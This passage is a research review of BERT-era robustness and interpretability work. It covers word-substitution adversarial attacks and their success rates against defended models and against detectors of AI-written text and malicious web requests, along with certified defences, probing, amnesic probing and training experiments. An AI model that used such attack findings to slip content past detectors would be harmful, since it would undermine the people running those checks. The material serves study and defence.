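The obvious defence is to add altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. Early results were mixed. In the TextFooler study, this training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Against BERT-Attack, accuracy on MNLI rose from 7.9% to 23.1%. Morris and colleagues found no significant improvement on the same film reviews, whether they added examples from TextFooler or from TFAdjusted.

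Hauser and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. During training, they replaced important words with random neighbours from the same set of word vectors, without running an attack. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on news items and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. They then had the system classify eight randomly altered copies of each text and add up the scores. This second step lowered the success rates to 3.9% and 4.4%, and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one point.

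Those last figures are probably too optimistic, because the attacks targeted the system without its second step. Someone attacking the complete system could search for changes that survive that step. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the test to later work. *SEP-Attack* (2026) illustrates the danger with another defence, SHIELD. Its attacks on a BERT protected by SHIELD succeeded 97.9% of the time on film reviews, far more often than earlier attacks.

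New defences are often tested against old attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses well-established methods such as TextFooler and PWWS, and explains that TextAttack, a widely used software library, has limited support for newer ones. The choice of attack makes a large difference to measured robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), a BERT model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 26.0% under TextFooler, but only to 58.2% under another attack, A2T.

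### Certified bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe, because a better search might succeed. Testing every combination of substitutes is rarely possible. If 20 words in a review have five permitted substitutes each, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Certification aims to prove that none of them changes the label.

One approach, interval bound propagation, calculates for each word the range of values covered by the vectors of all its permitted substitutes. It then calculates the highest and lowest value each number in the network could take as these ranges pass through the layers. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no combination of substitutes can change the answer. The ranges tend to widen at every layer, so the method may fail to prove that a deep network is safe even when it is. Hauser and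 colleagues wrote in 2021 that such methods did not scale to large models and datasets.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) trains models to minimize a different bound, on how sensitive the output can be to changes in the input, and reports higher certified accuracy on several datasets. *S-GBT* (2026) continues this work on growth bounds.

Randomized smoothing avoids tracing ranges through the network, which makes it easier to apply to a large language model. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier g for a text w as

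g(w) = argmax_c P[f(T(w)) = c]

Here f is the original classifier, T(w) is a copy of the text with some words randomly replaced by similar ones, and c is a label. The smoothed classifier gives whichever label is most probable over these random copies. If that label is more probable than any other by a large enough margin, changing a few words cannot change the answer. The second step of Hauser and colleagues' defence works similarly but has no proof. In practice, estimating the probabilities requires running the model on many copies for each answer.

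Either kind of guarantee covers only the substitutes on the list. If the list includes "baffling" as a substitute for "riveting", a certificate would show that the model labels both versions of the film review positive, which is undesirable because the swap changes the review's meaning. The dispute over valid examples therefore applies to defences as much as to attacks.

### Newer encoders and large language models

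The problem persists in ModernBERT, an encoder from late 2024. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) fine-tuned it to detect AI-written text, using training data that included altered texts. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught only 53.3% of AI texts after a mixture of word-level changes and 51.2% after paraphrasing. Detection may be unusually difficult because word choice is part of the evidence that a machine wrote the text, so these results may not carry over to film reviews or sentence pairs.

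*WADBERT* (2026) tested a detector of malicious web requests against five attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and the detector's accuracy under attack ranged from 63.2% to 83.9%. According to the study, high similarity scores don't guarantee that an altered request still has valid syntax or works as an attack. If it no longer works, letting it through may be correct.

Large language models seem to handle accidental noise better than encoders do. In *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), which tested models on finding events in Bangla news, encoders scored higher on clean text, but their scores fell more than those of large language models when the text contained spelling or speech-recognition errors. Training on noisy text narrowed the gap considerably. Severe noise still hurts large language models. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that typing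 errors cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B on school mathematics from 94.1% to 48.2%, with the model's extended reasoning switched off.

Larger models are often more robust than smaller ones of the same family. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that attacks on Qwen3 document-search models succeeded 25.1% of the time against the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 11.0% of the time against the one with 8 billion. The trend was less consistent for paraphrases. Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems. Spelling changes affected 10% of the answers from the model with 8 billion parameters and 2% from the one with 405 billion, while negation affected 22% and 18%. These were again single changes, so the 2% doesn't measure how well the largest model would resist an attacker who could keep trying.

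## Interventions: testing whether encoded information is used

A synonym attack changes the text but not the model, so it can't show which information in BERT's vectors the model used to answer. Probes have the same limitation. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested how far the information a model encodes can differ from the information it uses. They trained models on a task in which one property was useless, then probed for that property.

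### Tense in a task that doesn't need it

The task was natural language inference, and the property was tense. Ravichander and colleagues kept the 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model decide whether one sentence entailed the other. They trained models on these pairs and, for comparison, trained the same models on an equally large sample of MNLI with mixed tenses. They then froze the models and trained a probe to tell past from present in new sentences. The probe's training and test data contained different verbs, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

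The models were much simpler than BERT. One was a bag of words, which adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The others were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the sentence word by word. They used three ways of combining the results into one vector. The table gives the probe's accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Sentence encoder | Pretrained word vectors, mixed tenses | Pretrained word vectors, past only | Random starting vectors, mixed tenses | Random starting vectors, past only |
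|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 82.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |

The probe detected tense almost equally well whether or not tense had varied in the model's training data. Most of that information came from the pretrained word vectors, which already differ for "walked" and "walks" before any training on inference. Without pretrained vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, which is above chance. Errors in sorting the sentences by tense could account for a small part of this above-chance accuracy, since the automatic tense labels agreed with those of an existing probing dataset only 89% of the time. Such errors would not explain why the two kinds of training data gave such similar scores.

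Ravichander and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task where they controlled every letter. The premise and hypothesis were strings such as "ab" and "ba", and the premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Encoders with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c", so a model may keep useless information partly because it has spare capacity.

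Fine-tuning starts from BERT's whole pretrained network, not just its word vectors, so a probe may find entity types or roles in the fine-tuned model even if the new task never required them.

### Amnesic probing

Instead of changing the training data, an experimenter can take a finished model and delete a property from its vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with pretrained BERT-base. Their procedure for the top layer works as follows:

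1. Run text through BERT and collect the vector of each token, along with a label for the property, such as its part of speech.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label. Such a probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of vectors.
3. Project every vector onto the probe's null space. This removes the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction, so the probe now gives every token the same score.
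4. Train a new probe on the altered vectors, because the property may also be readable along another direction. Repeat the projection until a new probe does no more than one point better than always choosing the commonest label.
5. Give the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how many words it still gets right.
6. Start again from the original vectors and remove the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that BERT used the property.
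7. Add the correct labels to the altered vectors and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to account for the damage.

For a property with two values, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, write the projection as

P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

where θ is the list of the probe's weights and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Applied to a vector r, this gives

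r′ = r − θ (θ · r) / ‖θ‖²

and k rounds of removal give r′ = Pₖ … P₂P₁r.

An invented example with two numbers per vector shows what the projection removes and what it leaves. The probe's weights are (1, 1), so it adds the two numbers and gets 4 for each person and −4 for each place.

| Name | Original vector | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Pierre | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
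| London | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Paris | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) |

For Mary, θ · r is 4 and ‖θ‖² is 2, so the projection subtracts 2 from both numbers. Mary and London now have the same vector, as do Pierre and Paris, so no probe can distinguish the people from the places. The English names still differ from the French ones, so a network that used these vectors to choose between English and French would work as before, but one that had to choose between "who" and "where" would fail.

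### Which properties mattered

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties in turn. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal. The figures are percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
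|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link to another word | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions, especially on small grammatical words. With 12 labels and the target word masked, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the" and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. This makes sense because English has few conjunctions and thousands of nouns, so knowing that a word is a conjunction leaves far fewer options than knowing that it is a noun. In some sentences, BERT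 replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

Phrase boundaries are a good example of information that BERT encodes but doesn't use, at least at this point in the network. A probe could find them with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet deleting this information slightly improved word prediction. BERT may still use it earlier, because predictions got somewhat worse when the researchers masked the words and deleted phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead.

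Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical links among the properties that matter, but the evidence for this is weak. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 directions left the model able to predict hardly anything, whether those directions were chosen because they encoded grammatical links or picked at random.

A property's probe accuracy was a poor guide to its importance. Entity type had the highest probe accuracy and grammatical links the lowest, but removing the links did the most damage. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and lost word predictions, recalculated from the table, is −0.09. (Elazar and colleagues print 8.5, apparently in hundredths and with the sign reversed.) With only six properties, a correlation this close to zero could easily arise by chance even if the two were related. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one such case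 is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

### Removing more than the property

Random directions are a weak control because the directions a probe finds may also carry other useful information correlated with the property, which random directions are less likely to carry. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can find such directions even under favourable conditions.

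Suppose, for example, that the probe's training list contains only English people and French places, which among the four names are Mary and Paris. The line that best separates these two has the weights (3, 1) instead of (1, 1), because the difference in language also helps to tell them apart. Projecting along it moves both Mary and Paris to (0, 0). A new probe trained on the same list cannot separate them, so the procedure stops. But Pierre is now at (−0.8, 2.4) and London at (0.8, −2.4), so this person and place are still easy to tell apart. The projection has also unintentionally removed the difference in language between Mary and Paris.

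In this example the language helps the probe, but Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can pick up such extra information even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. A probe that maximises its margin will use the extra information if that information separates the examples closest to the boundary. More rounds of projection cannot repair the damage, and enough of them can reduce the vectors to zero. Their experiments also included classifiers that did not use the property at all. After the removal, these classifiers either began to use it or became less accurate at their main task. An experimenter who saw the drop in accuracy might wrongly conclude that the original classifier had relied on the property.

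Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests on BERT and compared null-space projection with two gentler methods. Mean projection trains no probe. For each label i it takes the direction

wᵢ = uᵢ − uᵣ

where uᵢ is the average vector of tokens with that label and uᵣ the average of all the others, and it removes these directions in a single pass. LEACE, a method from Belrose and colleagues, also removes few directions, and comes with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. The table gives the percentage of words right after each removal, with the result for random directions in brackets. BERT's accuracy before removal was again 94.1%.

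| Property removed | Null-space projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With null-space projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. This is partly to be expected, because the procedure removed 779 directions for grammatical links and 765 for detailed parts of speech. Removing that many random directions erases nearly all of a 768-dimensional space. The probes' directions overlap, so removing the same number of them leaves more of the space intact. In the version with masked words, removing 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425.

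The gentler methods removed between 12 and 45 directions, and removing that many at random had almost no effect. Targeted removal did clearly more damage every time, which is good evidence that BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. However, the losses were far smaller than in the original study by Elazar and colleagues. Removing the detailed parts of speech with LEACE caused a loss of 23 points, compared with 82 in that study, so most of the earlier loss probably came from removing other information.

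LEACE guarantees only that linear probes can't detect the removed property, and a network may be able to recover it from the information that remains. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and ran the remaining layers. When the input words were not masked, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. So even if removing a property doesn't change the output, BERT may still have used it in a form that the removal missed.

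### Grammatical number: deleting it and reversing it

Predicting a word draws on many kinds of information at once, so a loss of accuracy is hard to trace to one of them. Lasri and colleagues therefore chose a task that requires a particular property, grammatical number (whether a noun is singular or plural). In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go". This requires matching the verb to the singular "boy" rather than the plural "keys".

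One experiment used null-space projection to delete grammatical number from BERT-base's vectors, one layer at a time, and checked which verb form the model preferred. Deleting it from the subject noun lowered accuracy up to layer 8 and had no effect afterwards. Deleting it at the position of the masked verb lowered accuracy only after layer 9. So the information moves from the noun to the verb in the lower and middle layers. Much of it passes through other tokens, since blocking attention from the verb to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10%, while blocking attention from every token to the noun lowered it by up to 40%.

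A linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but deleting that information made no difference above layer 8. The network therefore uses the number information in that vector position in its lower layers but not, for this task, in its upper layers, a difference that the probe's score does not show.

Lasri and colleagues also swapped the directions, applying those the probes had found for nouns to the verb and those found for verbs to the noun. Neither had much effect. This suggests that the projections did not destroy a lot of unrelated information, since that should have done harm in both places.

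Deleting number still creates an odd situation, since English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural. An alternative is to reverse the property, so that the vector for a singular subject looks like that for a plural one. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared both approaches on BERT and the same verb task. They trained separate validation probes to check each altered vector, and scored the interventions on two counts. Completeness, C, measures how fully the intended change took place. Selectivity, S, measures how little another property changed, here the number of a distracting noun like "keys". (Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name is a different thing.) Reliability combines them in the same way that F1 combines precision and recall:

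R = 2CS / (C + S)

| Intervention on the top layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal along the probes' directions (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Reversal guided by a non-linear probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Deletion by null-space projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Deletion by RLACE, another linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and null-space projection use the same probes and differ only in how they change a vector. AlterRep reverses the encoded information by pushing the vector to the far side of the probe's boundary, while null-space projection deletes the information by flattening the vector onto the boundary. Reversal was nevertheless much more reliable than deletion. The ranking was different in layers 1 to 9, where non-linear reversals were the most reliable, but deletion ranked near the bottom in almost every layer.

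Deletion's low completeness may partly come from the way Canby and colleagues measure it. After a perfect deletion, the validation probe should give singular and plural a probability of 50% each. A completeness of 0.33 means it still gave one of them about 83% on average, but the measure doesn't account for whether that was the correct one. The probe wasn't trained on vectors without number, so it might give one option a high probability even when the vector contains no information about number. Canby and colleagues raise this possibility and attribute the problem to the idea of deletion rather than to any particular method.

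The effects on behaviour also suggest reversal rather than general damage to the vectors. Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep made it choose the wrong one in nearly every case. General damage would more likely have left about half its answers right. At the top layer, though, this is not a very demanding test, because the vector at the masked position is used directly to predict the word, and the subject's number there is almost the same thing as the verb's form. Lasri and colleagues' deletions at the noun, many layers below the output, are more informative about how BERT arrives at its answer.

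Canby and colleagues distinguish both approaches from interchange interventions, which take a vector computed from one input and insert it into the computation for another input that differs only in the property of interest. The inserted vector comes from a real sentence, so the method avoids nouns that are neither singular nor plural. They cite Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), whose title states that neural inference models "partially embed theories of lexical entailment and negation". Lexical entailment is the relation between words such as "poodle" and "dog", where anything that is a poodle is also a dog.

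### When information counts as a representation

Philosophers have a related dispute about what it takes for a system to represent something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions which, if a system's internal state meets them all, are enough for that state to represent a feature:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
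3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour that relates to the feature.
4. The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. A person exploits the information about the streets when they navigate with the map, but not when they mop up milk with it. The information about the ink plays no part in any behaviour related to ink, so Yetman concludes that the map does not represent the ink.

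A probe tests the first condition, and interventions mainly test the second and fourth. Adversarial tests bear on the third, although robust behaviour in Yetman's sense need not be correct. For example, a person who always holds a map upside down is still using it, even though they will reliably get lost.

The number of a subject noun has a good claim to meet all four conditions in BERT's lower layers. Entity type in the coreference system that stumbled over Sam Rusnock may fail the third. But this would not establish what Rogers and colleagues inferred from the name replacements, that BERT has no general idea of a named entity. Yetman stays neutral on whether the conditions are necessary, so a state that misses one of them might still be a representation. (The conclusion about the ink seems to treat the fourth as necessary, which sits awkwardly with this neutrality.)

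Researchers have also begun to look for information about answers that newer language models do not give. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, reports that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found traces of correct continuations that a model had not chosen. Sion tested whether a model that picks one of several paths in a simple written world also encodes where the others lead. One probe could identify the target simply by eliminating the chosen path. A stricter version used pairs of worlds with the same chosen path but a different one of the two rejected paths continuing. The probe was then right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Sion does not take this as proof that the information is absent, and ran no intervention to test whether a rejected path had influenced the choice.

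### Entity types and semantic roles

Among these studies, only Elazar and colleagues directly tested whether BERT uses entity types, by removing that information from its representations. The removal lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 83.1%, while removing random directions lowered it to 92.6%. With the target words masked, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 48.4%, compared with 56.9% for random directions. When the researchers then supplied the correct labels in the unmasked experiment, accuracy rose to 96.1%, close to the 97% to 98% that BERT reached with such labels and no removal. This is fairly good evidence that pretrained BERT uses something connected with entity type to predict words.

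However, much of what the projection deleted could be the difference between names and ordinary words, rather than between people and places. The most common label covered 86% of the tokens and was presumably the one for words outside any name. In that case, BERT would make mistakes by proposing an ordinary word where a name belongs, even if it never confused Mary with London. Removing only the distinction between people and places would show whether BERT uses it.

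The result also depends on null-space projection, which carries the risks that Kumar and colleagues describe. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the test with LEACE because the data were unavailable. They add that null-space projection had given no clear results for the properties they left out, but this is true only of phrase boundaries. For entity types, the model performed more than nine points worse after the targeted removal than after the random one, so a new test would be worthwhile.

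Elazar and colleagues also did not test a system that finds names or resolves coreference. Such a system may rely on entity type more or less than word prediction does, so it is still unknown whether the system that confused Rusnock with Gingrich used the marking for persons.

None of these studies deletes or alters semantic roles in BERT, so they provide no direct evidence of whether BERT uses them. The closest test applied LEACE to grammatical links, whose labels include subject and object, and lowered word prediction by about seven points. But many of the 41 labels have nothing to do with who acts on whom, and a word's grammatical function doesn't always match its semantic role. In "John was pushed by Mary", John is the subject but Mary does the pushing. A proper test would reverse the roles inside the model, as AlterRep reverses number. The experimenter would give BERT "Mary pushed John",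 alter the two names' vectors so that a probe classifies John as the one pushing, and check whether BERT now answers "John" when asked who pushed.

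## Training experiments: what decides which information a model uses

Interventions can show whether a trained model uses a property, but not why training led it to use that property instead of another. To find out why, researchers vary the training. A toy system with two numbers per name is enough to show how a model can encode a property perfectly but hardly use it.

### Two numbers and one label

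Suppose the first number in each name's vector, a, is its entity type, 1 for a person and −1 for a place. The second, b, is a cue tied to the particular name, such as how often pretraining text used it like a person's name. In the training data, b always equals 3a. A developer trains a logistic regression, which is about as simple as the output layer of a fine-tuned BERT, to predict the type. It calculates a score

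z = w₁a + w₂b

and answers "person" if the score is positive and "place" if it is negative. Training reduces the loss L = log(1 + e^(−az)). Gradient descent changes the two weights in proportion to

−∂L/∂w₁ = g · a² = g

−∂L/∂w₂ = g · ab = 3g

where g = 1 / (1 + e^(az)), which is always positive. Every step raises the second weight three times as much as the first, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 1 to 3 however long the training lasts. If they end at c and 3c, the score is c(a + 3b).

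| Name | a | b | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1 | 3 | 10c | person, right |
| London | −1 | −3 | −10c | place, right |
| Rusnock | 1 | 0 | c | person, right |
| Jordan (a man) | 1 | −3 | −8c | place, wrong |

For names like those in training, nine tenths of the score comes from the cue. A new name with b = −3a gets a score of c(a − 9a) = −8ca, which always has the wrong sign. Replacing it with a familiar name, as RESEMBLE does, would restore b = 3a and correct the answer.

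A probe that reads only the first number is right about all four names. Training would produce such a probe if b matched a in exactly half of the probe's examples, because the changes to the second weight would cancel out. But a probe trained only on names like Mary and London would learn the same weights as the system and would also get Jordan wrong.

The toy case is much simpler than fine-tuning BERT. In BERT's vectors, entity type may be spread across several numbers, and fine-tuning changes those vectors as well as the output weights. Real cues also have exceptions. If the training data included a few names like Jordan, gradient descent would eventually get every name right, because the loss can't approach zero while any answer is wrong.

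The factor of 3 was also assumed, though trained networks seem to give some features this kind of head start. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) took small networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature, and trained new classifiers on their vectors. The classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature when both features predicted the new label well, and about equally on the two when both predicted it poorly.

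### Ease of extraction and exceptions to the shortcut

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a model's choice between a shortcut and the feature that really determines the label depends on two things. One is how easily the model can extract each of them. The other is the share of training examples that have the shortcut without the feature, which are the exceptions that count against the shortcut. They measured ease of extraction by description length (MDL), and compared the shortcut s with the deciding feature t:

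relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A value above 1 means that the deciding feature is the easier one to extract.

They first trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. Half of the 200,000 training sequences had both the shortcut and the deciding feature, and half had neither. The researchers replaced between 0% and 50% of these sequences with exceptions. When the deciding feature was whether the sequence contained a 1 (ratio 1.259), the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training data were exceptions. When the deciding feature was whether the first and last numbers matched (ratio 0.001), the network still made errors even when a large share of the data were exceptions. Three of the four deciding features they tried had ratios of 0.002 or less, so this experiment mostly compares one easy feature with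 three hard ones.

In a broader experiment with BERT and other language models, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, each with a different pairing of rule and shortcut. In one, the rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" follows the rule and has the shortcut, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has the shortcut but breaks the rule. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of exceptions at which the fine-tuned model reached an F1 above 99.

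The easier the rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer exceptions the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In the most favourable cases, a model followed the rule even with no exceptions in its training data. For BERT, the shortcut's description length alone gave a correlation of −0.71, so a large part of the effect depended on how hard the shortcut was to detect.

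The link between ease of extraction and use may be partly built into the method. A probe normally leaves the model's weights frozen, but Lovering and colleagues let them change while measuring description length. They also measured the rule's description length by training the model to separate exceptions from examples with both features, the same distinction it later needed to ignore the shortcut. If a model learns this distinction quickly when trained on it alone, it isn't surprising that it also needs fewer examples of it when it could use a shortcut instead. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature.

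Lovering and colleagues' account fits BERT's failure on the swapped sentences in HANS. The pairs that contradict the lexical overlap shortcut make up only 0.07% of MNLI's training data, less than the smallest share of exceptions that Lovering and colleagues added. The comparison is loose, because only about 2,400 MNLI pairs have complete overlap.

### How much pretraining it takes to prefer grammar

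A model might need much less pretraining to encode a feature than to prefer using it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured encoding and preference separately. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the released RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

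They fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. For example, every sentence in one class had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while every sentence in the other class had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two properties, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length and capitalisation, made 20 tasks. Including control tasks, different learning rates and different proportions of exceptions in the training data, the study had 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

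In the control tasks, only one feature predicted the label. Most models did almost perfectly on these, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. When the grammatical rule and the surface rule both fitted the data, every model except the released RoBERTa-base showed a clear overall preference for the surface rule, including models that had passed the controls.

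The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with exceptions to the surface rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of exceptions at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (released model) | partly, with no exceptions |

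The training sets had about 10,000 sentences, so 0.1% is about ten sentences. On one task, which paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalisation, ten exceptions were enough for the released model, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred.

The results also depended on the kind of shortcut. Most models ignored sentence length even without training on any exceptions, but strongly favoured capitalisation over grammar. Even the released model often followed the surface rule.

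Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammatical features early but need far more text to learn to prefer them. The controls support the first conclusion well. The effect of going from 1 billion to 30 billion words is less clear, because the released model's training text also included news, web pages and stories, whereas the other models had only Wikipedia and books. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, which falls between the two. The features tested were all grammatical, so the thresholds may not hold for entity types or semantic roles.

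### One hundred runs of the same training

Fine-tuning can produce quite different models even when the pretrained weights and the training data are the same. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the same BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

On ordinary MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. The 0% in the original HANS study was therefore at the bottom of the range. Scores on the other overlap pairs varied about as much, except on those with a passive premise, where no model got more than 4% right.

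Sampling error can't explain this spread. HANS has 1,000 pairs of each type, which would produce random differences of about one percentage point, and the standard deviation between the models was 17 points. On ordinary test sets, sampling error can explain much of the variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times to detect paraphrases and found a standard deviation of 0.80 points in the error rate. It estimated that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of similar test items. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between the models.

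All 100 models also scored at least 93% on overlap pairs where the correct answer was "entailment", so the better models weren't just answering "non-entailment" more often.

All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, so a probe of those weights can't predict which models will fail on the swapped pairs. The MNLI score can't either, so a developer who fine-tunes BERT once and checks only that score doesn't know whether the model will fail on them.

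McCoy and colleagues think the training loss has many minima that are about equally good, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work gives this some support. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, or low regions of the loss.

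### A few hundred swapped sentences

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested two hypotheses by adding sentences to MNLI. Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT encodes the roles but fine-tuning gave it too little reason to use them, so a small number of suitable examples should be enough to change its behaviour. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, BERT lacks the information and would have to learn from scratch how each construction affects meaning, which should take many more examples and help little with other constructions.

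Their best method swapped the subject and object of sentences from MNLI, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", for example. They labeled each pair of original and swapped sentences "neutral" and added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data. The table shows BERT-base's accuracy on HANS in percent, averaged over 100 runs without added pairs and over 15 runs for each number of added pairs.

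| Type of HANS pair | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase, not entailed | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clause, not entailed | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| "And", not entailed | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passive, not entailed | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Passive, entailed | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |
| All entailed overlap pairs | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |

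With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT got every swapped pair right, and its MNLI score stayed at 84%. It also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. For example, it learned that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" doesn't entail "The banker called the tourists". When the researchers added pairs with shuffled words and random labels instead, BERT did not improve significantly.

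BERT improved partly by answering "non-entailment" more often, which lowered its accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs from 96% to 77%. But its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose by more, from 28% to 73% overall, so it also got better at telling the two apart. Min and colleagues take this as support for the missed connection hypothesis, and 405 examples do seem too few to teach BERT the difference between subjects and objects from scratch. A comparison with an unpretrained network given the same examples would have made the case stronger, but they tested only BERT.

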